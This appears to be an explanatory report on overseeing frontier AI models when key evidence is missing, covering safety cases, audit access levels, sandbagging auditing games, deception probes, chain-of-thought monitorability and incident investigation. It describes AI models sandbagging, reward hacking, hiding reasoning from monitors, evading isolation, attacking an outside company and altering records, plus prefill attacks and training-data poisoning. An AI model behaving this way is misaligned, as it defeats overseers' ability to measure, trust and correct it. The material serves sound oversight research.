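# Overseeing AI models when the strongest evidence about them is missing

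## What is strong evidence about a model, and how does it go missing?

AI oversight means checking whether an AI model is safe enough for its developer's intended use, and acting on the answer. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Its developers don't write its behaviour line by line, so nobody can check its safety by reading a design. Developers, outside evaluators and governments have to infer how safe it is from evidence, and they often lack the evidence that would help most.

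### Safety cases, audits and release decisions

The judgement matters most at a release decision, when a company chooses whether to make a model available, to whom, and under what restrictions. The company can publish the weights for anyone to copy, sell access over the internet, or keep the model for its own staff.

One way to prepare for the decision is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry took up the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other dangerous industries followed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched how a developer might write one for a frontier model. An invented example, cut down to three lines:

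- Claim: this model, behind a chat service that filters its answers, will not help an amateur make a biological weapon.
- Argument: an amateur would need help with laboratory problems that textbooks leave unsolved, and a model that cannot solve such problems cannot give that help.
- Evidence: the model failed a set of laboratory troubleshooting tests, and outside biologists spent three weeks trying to get useful help from it without success.

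A full safety case also defines its scope (the system, users and safeguards it covers) and what counts as "safe enough". In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

The middle line, the argument, is easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The argument lets a reader work out how much a claim is weakened when a piece of evidence is missing. Without the biologists' report in the example, a reader can see that the claim rests on test scores alone. Buhl and colleagues also treat the system as unsafe by default until the argument is convincing, so a gap in the evidence counts against release.

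An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an evaluation, which measures some property of a model or a company. An evaluator might report that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems. An auditor would check whether the company ran that test as it described, whether it tested the right system, and whether the result supports the company's public claims. The paper also grades audits by how much confidence readers can place in their conclusions.

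### What an evaluator can do with each kind of access

In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, someone asks a model for bomb-making instructions and threatens to delete it if it refuses, and the model complies. What an evaluator can learn from the incident depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out four main terms for describing that access.

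With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to discover that the threat works, try hundreds of variants and run standard sets of test questions, but not to learn why the safeguard failed. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. Those probabilities show how close the model came to refusing, and an automated search can use them to find wordings that work better.

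White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while handling a request) and its gradients, which show how a small change anywhere would alter the output. The evaluator can then try to trace the failure to particular components, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether an ability the developer had suppressed comes back. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. It might reveal that the developer never trained the model to resist threats, or that the developer's own testers found the same flaw months earlier and did not fix it.

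Evaluators can have white-box access without being given the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model remotely but cannot copy it. The line between black-box and grey-box access also varies between sources. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box evaluators sometimes get to read a model's written reasoning, but the glossary of Brundage and colleagues classifies this as grey-box access. An evaluator who reports "black-box access" therefore has to say what that included.

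In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and stress that one model can behave very differently from one application to the next. Cen and Alur (2024) view black-box testing more favorably in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that an output is definitely something the system produced, whereas evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive, and that the same test works on any model however its developer built it. They treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but acknowledge that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

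These positions are more compatible than they may seem. A black-box test gives about the strongest evidence possible when it finds a failure, but much weaker evidence when it finds none, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions.

### From behaviour to statistics

Behavioural evidence is what an evaluator learns by giving a model inputs and observing what it does. For example, an evaluator might send 10,000 requests and see no harmful answers. Statistical evidence is a rate inferred from those observations, such as how often the model will give harmful answers in use. The inference holds only under the assumptions that the test requests resemble the real ones and that the model treats both alike.

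*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines models that misbehave only under a condition that rarely occurs in tests. Suppose the condition is common in real use but appears in only one test request in a million. An evaluator who runs 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of meeting it, so the tests will almost certainly find no misbehaviour whether or not the model is safe. Even if the test results are recorded accurately, the rate of misbehaviour estimated from them can be badly wrong for real use.

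Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence overturns it, as a court does with a burden of proof. The choice of presumption matters when evidence is missing, because too little evidence leaves the presumption in place. An audit with little evidence therefore leaves a system in use if the auditor presumed that it complies with the rules, but keeps it off the market if the auditor presumed that it is unsafe, as in a safety case.

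### The strong kinds of evidence

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources an auditor could use, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. Five kinds of evidence are especially useful for judging the model itself, because each lets an auditor answer a question that can't be settled from outputs alone.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
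| Internals | Weights, activations, gradients | Why does the model behave as it does, and what could it do that it has not shown? |
| Training records | Data, methods, saved earlier versions, accounts of computing power used | What did the developer teach the model, and did the lessons include the tests? |
| Logs | Records of what the model and the software around it did | What has the model actually done? |
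| Readable reasoning | The intermediate steps a model writes out while working, also known as its chain of thought | How did it seem to reach its answer, and was it holding back? |
| Verified weights | Proof that the model running in a given place is the one the evaluator examined | Do the findings apply to the model people are using? |

Casper and colleagues illustrate why internals are strong evidence with the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect even-handed replies and hope that they are typical. Access to internals lets the auditor check whether the model's activations differ between users who have said they are conservative and those who have said they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two apart, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that difference. They acknowledge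 that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis up to large models.

One kind of evidence can rarely replace another. Logs can show that a coding agent deleted a database but not why. Readable reasoning may explain why, though Casper and colleagues note that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. Complete knowledge of one set of weights is of little use if the company is serving a different set.

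### Five ways evidence goes missing

Any of this evidence can be missing for one of five reasons: nobody produced it, the developer withholds it from the evaluator, the evaluator sees it but the public does not, it exists but cannot be trusted, or it no longer applies because the system has changed. The reason matters because a remedy for one of these problems often does not help with the others.

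The largest gap may be evidence that nobody has produced. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers, so even an auditor with full access could not find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some everyday faults of AI agents, such as relying on outdated information, may show up only in real use. Access alone cannot supply such evidence, so someone has to run the experiment or release the model to a small group and watch how it behaves.

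Withheld evidence exists on the developer's servers, but the evaluator cannot reach it or has too little time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Developers have real reasons for caution, since leaks could help attackers or competitors, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements, can address most of these concerns. Casper and colleagues, however, expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. The remedy is to bargain for access or compel it. Until that works, the evaluator should state what the developer refused to provide.

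Sometimes an outside evaluator can see evidence that the public cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, had begun to receive much the same access as its employees. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

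The knowledge exists but readers cannot check it, so more testing would not fix the problem. METR partly addressed this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator with the same access would help more. Cotra, who takes part in METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled everything.

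Evidence can also be available but too unreliable to depend on. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier findings that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Unlimited access to the survey would not have fixed these problems. Test scores can also be unreliable if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging). The response in such cases is to discount the evidence or replace it with a different kind.

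Some evidence was good when it was collected but has since expired. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the weights stay the same but the system's behaviour changes because the company connects a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites the standing instructions. If an evaluator tests a model that cannot browse the web and the company switches browsing on a week later, the results still describe the old system, but nobody uses it any more. Tests also become outdated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a sufficiently stealthy model will by definition defeat the tests for stealth.

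When evidence about a model expires, the remedy is to test again, preferably at a point decided in advance. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training. Past those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

### Two senses of "degrade"

When evidence about a model is lost, oversight degrades in one of two ways. Claims about the model may narrow to fit the remaining evidence, or they may stay the same while scrutiny weakens.

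DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers, because it did badly on tests of stealth and of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). External reviewers judged that eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones, and objected that DeepMind had treated doubtful results as reliable. On stealth, they proposed a weaker claim that the evidence could support: failure on these tasks suggests that the model lacks some core skills that stealth requires, but does not settle whether it could scheme covertly in real use.

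Feakins and colleagues recall two terms that safety engineers have long used for ways a safety case can fail. In "paper safety", the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion without scrutiny. "Shelf-ware" is a case that nobody reads after release, though the developer should keep revising it for as long as the system runs.

Weaker scrutiny is more dangerous when the claim about the model stays the same, because the people who decide on release may see no difference. A board that reads "unable to scheme" will probably approve the same release whether eleven independent tests support the claim or three. If the developer can claim only that the model lacks certain skills, it is not obvious that the company should offer it to millions of people with broad permissions, so someone has to restrict the release or find more evidence. That takes time and money, so commercial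 pressure favours leaving the claim unchanged. A developer that can refuse access to independent testers and keep its claim also has little reason to grant access the next time.

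## How much more do evaluators find when they can look inside a model?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They based this on a survey of auditing methods, sorted by the access each one requires, and did not compare how auditors with different access performed on the same model. Other researchers have since run such experiments, usually by planting a flaw in a model and measuring which tools help an investigator who doesn't know what the flaw is. Fine-tuning has worked well in these experiments. Tools for reading a model's internals have done worse than the survey would suggest, and in several experiments clever prompting beat them.

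### The methods that need internals

An auditor with black-box access can still use a program to search for harmful inputs by trial and error. But according to Casper and colleagues, the auditor can't use attacks that rely on gradients, explain the model's behavior from its own computations, or fine-tune it.

An attack, in this sense, is an input designed to make a system fail. A program with access to gradients can follow them towards a failure. On image systems, this works far better than blind search. Text is harder because a word can't change by a small amount, as the brightness of a pixel can. Evaluators can get around this by altering the model's activations directly and looking for failures. Such attacks may help them find backdoors, whose hidden triggers a tester is unlikely to type by chance.

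The loss here is smaller than the list suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones. An attacker can also develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

To explain a model's decision, an auditor who can't see inside the model can change one part of an input, such as the age on a loan application, and check whether the decision changes. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods often mislead because they don't reliably identify what caused the decision.

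Fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples may be enough to bring back a suppressed ability. An auditor who can only prompt the model may get refusals or poor answers and wrongly conclude that the ability is absent.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the flaw was a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the developer did not intend. Three of the four investigating teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internals, did materially better than a team without access to data. That supports wider access, but a comparison of four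 teams can't separate the value of seeing internals from the value of seeing data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute set a harder problem. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the models had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. In the first phase, a blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could also fine-tune the models.

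| Model | What it was | Blue team's credence that it sandbagged, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a weaker model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, Cedar was the only model it would have released. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, including the probability that model gave each possible next word, so Cedar's deliberate failures looked like genuine mistakes. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but it did find suspicious behaviour in Yew, which was the same weaker model with extra layers that do nothing.

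Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after the blue team trained it on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, but removing it is enough for an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do.

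This game doesn't show how much access to internals helps on its own either, since the blue team could examine activations from the start. The team's deception detector gave Cedar unusually high scores, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on them. The sample was tiny, and a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to pursue a goal. How much black-box testing misses also depends on how hard someone has worked to defeat it. In a practice round with cruder sandbaggers and no decoy habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no harmless model.

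### Where black-box tools did as well or better

Games with human investigators are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

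The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. A helper model wrote many fragments of text, the target continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with stronger training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations in the direction of honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

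These figures depend partly on the investigator's skill. In one case, the model being investigated cheated on programming tests, and a white-box tool found signs of competitive programming's input and output formats in the model's activations. But the investigator agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

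*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with models that use a secret while denying they know it. One such model tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The best method was the prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. Such attacks revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. White-box tools generally beat the baseline too, but by less. A model can refuse a question without drawing on the secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

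In both experiments, black-box access includes abilities that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as writing the start of the model's reply or having the model write the user's side of the conversation. An evaluator with a normal account would probably do about as well as the agent that could only chat. On this evidence, an evaluator with little bargaining power should ask for control over the conversation format before asking for access to activations.

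How much it helps to look inside a model also depends on whether the model explains itself honestly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. A third learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation confidently. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict more of them.

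When the explanations were true, the agent that asked for them predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly, more than with any white-box tool. When they were false, the agent that asked for them did slightly worse than with no tool (73.1% against 75.0%). The best white-box method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, reached 78.7%. When there were no explanations, this method reached 79.7%, compared with 75.0% for no tool. Its lead grew to about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions. Most other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit, because they mainly picked up which facts were in the input, such as the car's colour, rather than which facts settled the decision.

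Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *D* be the record of past decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If *I* is 0.02 nats, even a perfect analyst gains at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals everything about the decision, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing, however deep the access.

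### How a linear probe works, and how often it errs

The detector that the blue team distrusted was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled activations. Taylor and colleagues told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the model's activations. Each recording is a long list of numbers, *a*.
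2. Fit a direction. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones. The weights, *w*, define a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. Score new text. The score is *w* · *a* + *b*, where *b* is a constant, often averaged over all the words of a response.
4. Set a threshold. The auditor runs the probe on harmless conversations and picks a cut-off that flags, say, 1% of them. That is the false-alarm rate. The share of deceptive responses above the cut-off is the detection rate.

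Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an auditor would use. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, well within that range, but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. On a busy service, even a 1% rate produces many false alarms, at 10,000 for every million honest exchanges.

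The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers got the activations by replaying the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. An auditor with only black-box access to one model can therefore still use a probe on another. Such a probe can detect only what can be inferred from the transcript, not anything the original model computed but left out of it.

A more serious problem appears in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Its detector had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models, but most of the deceptive responses in the test came from models instructed to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 were spontaneous for the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. The detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished spontaneous deception, which is the kind an auditor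 of a real model most needs to catch.

### The case against relying on internals

The most immediate objection is that probes raise false alarms. The double negatives that the red team planted in Baobab and Oak set off the blue team's probes, and the blue team found no clean way to correct for them. Negation is a known weakness of probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes confused it with lying.

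Probes also transfer badly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data, and a probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle with chat. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. One response is to train on more varied lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and reports that the resulting probes detect sabotage and catch deception the model never puts into words.

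A method that worked on one model can fail on the next. The blue team learned that its probe for Oak was useless when it told Oak to sandbag and the probe's scores did not rise. Other auditors could easily run the same check. A harder problem is that a probe needs examples on which the model is known to be honest, and an auditor can't be sure of that with an untrusted model. If the model is also deceptive on the "honest" examples, the baseline will be too high and the probe will miss deception elsewhere.

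Planted flaws are also artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged diffusely in ordinary training. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft. They had trained two of their three types of model without unrelated chat data, and white-box tools looked unrealistically effective on one of those two.

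Experiments with planted flaws can also understate the value of internal access. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training damages a model's general abilities. When they retrained some of Zhong and colleagues' models more gently, one white-box tool tended to improve most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. They then planted biases in a medical question-answering model and audited 163 versions of it. All three white-box tools they tried helped to uncover a racial bias. For an age bias, however, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Nobody knows which way of planting a flaw best imitates a natural one, so the experiments could overstate or understate the value of internal access.

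### The loss by type of claim

Seth and Sankarapu judge that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has a capability or to bound its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objectives and does not deceive. Their division leaves out the claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, which many safety cases need. The experiments suggest rough estimates for five types of claim.

| Claim | Loss from having black-box access alone | Main evidence |
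|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain flaw | Little or none, if the evaluator controls the conversation format | Sheshadri and colleagues; Cywiński and colleagues |
| The model lacks a certain ability | Large, if the model may be hiding it | Taylor and colleagues |
| The model decides by a certain rule | None if it explains itself honestly; otherwise 3 to 5 points of accuracy, or about 10 with very few examples | Zhong and colleagues |
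| A given response is deceptive | Anywhere from almost nothing to most detections | *AgentDecept*; *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*; Seth and Sankarapu |
| The model has no hidden aim | Unmeasured | None |

The estimate for missing abilities is based on only two sandbagging models, but it is the one most worth acting on. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 remotely, so fine-tuning, the most useful part of white-box access, may also be among the easiest to grant safely.

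For deceptive responses, the range reflects everything the probes caught, including some responses that would have looked suspicious to a careful reader of the transcript anyway. Evaluators who can't look inside the model therefore probably miss less than the detection rates imply.

The experiments on hidden aims measure how often investigators find a planted one, not how much a failed search should reassure anyone. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden aim, for reasons a later section explains, and nobody has yet ruled one out by looking at a model's internals either. In the sandbagging game, the blue team could examine activations and still gave each of the three harmless models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging.

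## What can be concluded without logs or readable reasoning?

An evaluator who can't look inside a model may still have a record of what it did. Such records matter most for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions on a single task. Suppose a coding agent returns a program that passes every test. The agent may have solved the problem, or it may have edited the tests. A log of its actions shows which it did, and logs from many runs show how often it cheats. Its written reasoning may also show why, for instance whether it misread the instructions or knew it was breaking them.

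In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that checking a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking its actions and outputs alone.

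### Records nobody kept, and records nobody can trust

Some of the evidence an investigator might want after an AI incident was never recorded. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks such evidence by how quickly it disappears. A model's activations disappear first because the next request may overwrite them. The full text the model was working from, including its instructions and any documents it looked up, is usually lost when the request ends unless the surrounding software saved it. Logs are usually easy to recover if anyone kept them. Weights and training data last longest, but they tend to stay with the developer, so the people first harmed by an incident are often the least able to explain it.

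An agreement may still let an evaluator obtain records that a developer is withholding, or have the developer's staff search them, but it cannot provide logs that nobody kept.

Reasoning can also be visible and still mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps the model needed to reach its answer. Neither measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model used. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. Even faithful reasoning is of little use if the monitor is too weak to notice the harm.

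How far to trust a model's reasoning depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may make that reasoning reflect its decisions less faithfully. Rewarding only the final answers can have a similar but weaker effect, since some of the same weights may produce both the answers and the reasoning. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An evaluator with only the transcripts would probably not have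 known about the accidental grading.

### Models that need to write less down

A model's written reasoning is a good place to look for a plan only if the model has to write the plan down. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

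One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. AISI expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems estimated to take about 6.

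A separate group tested a wider range of tasks, including puzzles and causal reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

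Finding no sign of a plan in a model's reasoning used to be fair evidence against any plan that would take a person more than a few minutes to work out. Given these results, that threshold may be closer to half an hour for Astra if planning a deception resembles solving puzzles, which the experiments did not test. If the reasoning does contain a plan, that is still good evidence that the model has one.

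AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no data on how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI describes a similar change in its safety report on Astra. Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

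Watching a model's actions does not fully make up for the loss of logs or readable reasoning. In AISI's simulations, a monitor that saw only actions missed recent models' attempts to leave a restricted environment more often than it missed earlier models' attempts.

Astra's release started a public argument about this. TNW (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the model's ability to solve hard problems "in its head" extremely concerning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Two months later, he was a senior author of a paper that predicted monitoring would get harder anyway.

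In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how four parts of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability: how well the model reasons without writing, and how well it controls what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

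Of these causes, better text prediction is one a developer can hardly give up, since it is much of what makes a model capable. The developer has more choice over how it uses rewards and model-generated text, so an evaluator can ask about both before deciding how much to trust the model's reasoning.

### One incident at three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant, with access to stored documents and a transaction tool. Over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the model's training data, corrupted a stored document or slipped instructions into the assistant's input. The provider may have changed the model, or the controls on the transaction tool may have been weak.

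The regulator starts with black-box access, the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the behaviour was caused by the model or by what the model was given to read. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model. The paper gives its conclusion low confidence.

The firm has grey-box access, meaning it can see prompts, stored documents, and logs of the assistant's actions and of the transaction checks. It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence account of what happened in the firm's own system. Without its logs, the firm would be in much the same position as the regulator.

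The provider has white-box access, which in this paper includes the training data, and traces the steering to poisoned training examples. The paper rates this finding as high confidence.

The final incident report gives each claim its own confidence grade: high for the poisoned training data, medium for the pathway through the firm's system, and low for the behaviour seen from outside. This is much more useful than one grade for the whole investigation, because a reader can act on the strong claim without accepting the weaker ones.

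The grades are debatable. If the regulator's transcripts are authentic, they are strong evidence that the assistant recommended the product in those conversations. It is less clear why the older model did so and whether the present model would do it again. Whether the behaviour happened, whether it happens regularly and what caused it probably each need a separate grade. The high grade for the provider may also be generous, since the paper warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and do not prove causation. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the scheme across a set of real investigations.

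### What METR could learn from OpenAI's records

An investigation in summer 2026 shows how conclusions change as investigators get more records. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of them accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff and Greenblatt to investigate. After three visits, they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

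| Visit | Main records | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, later 285; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with about 30% of the relevant activity | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
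| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, with just over 90% of activity on the message board | Who wrote which messages, how the joint projects developed, and that agents had altered some records |

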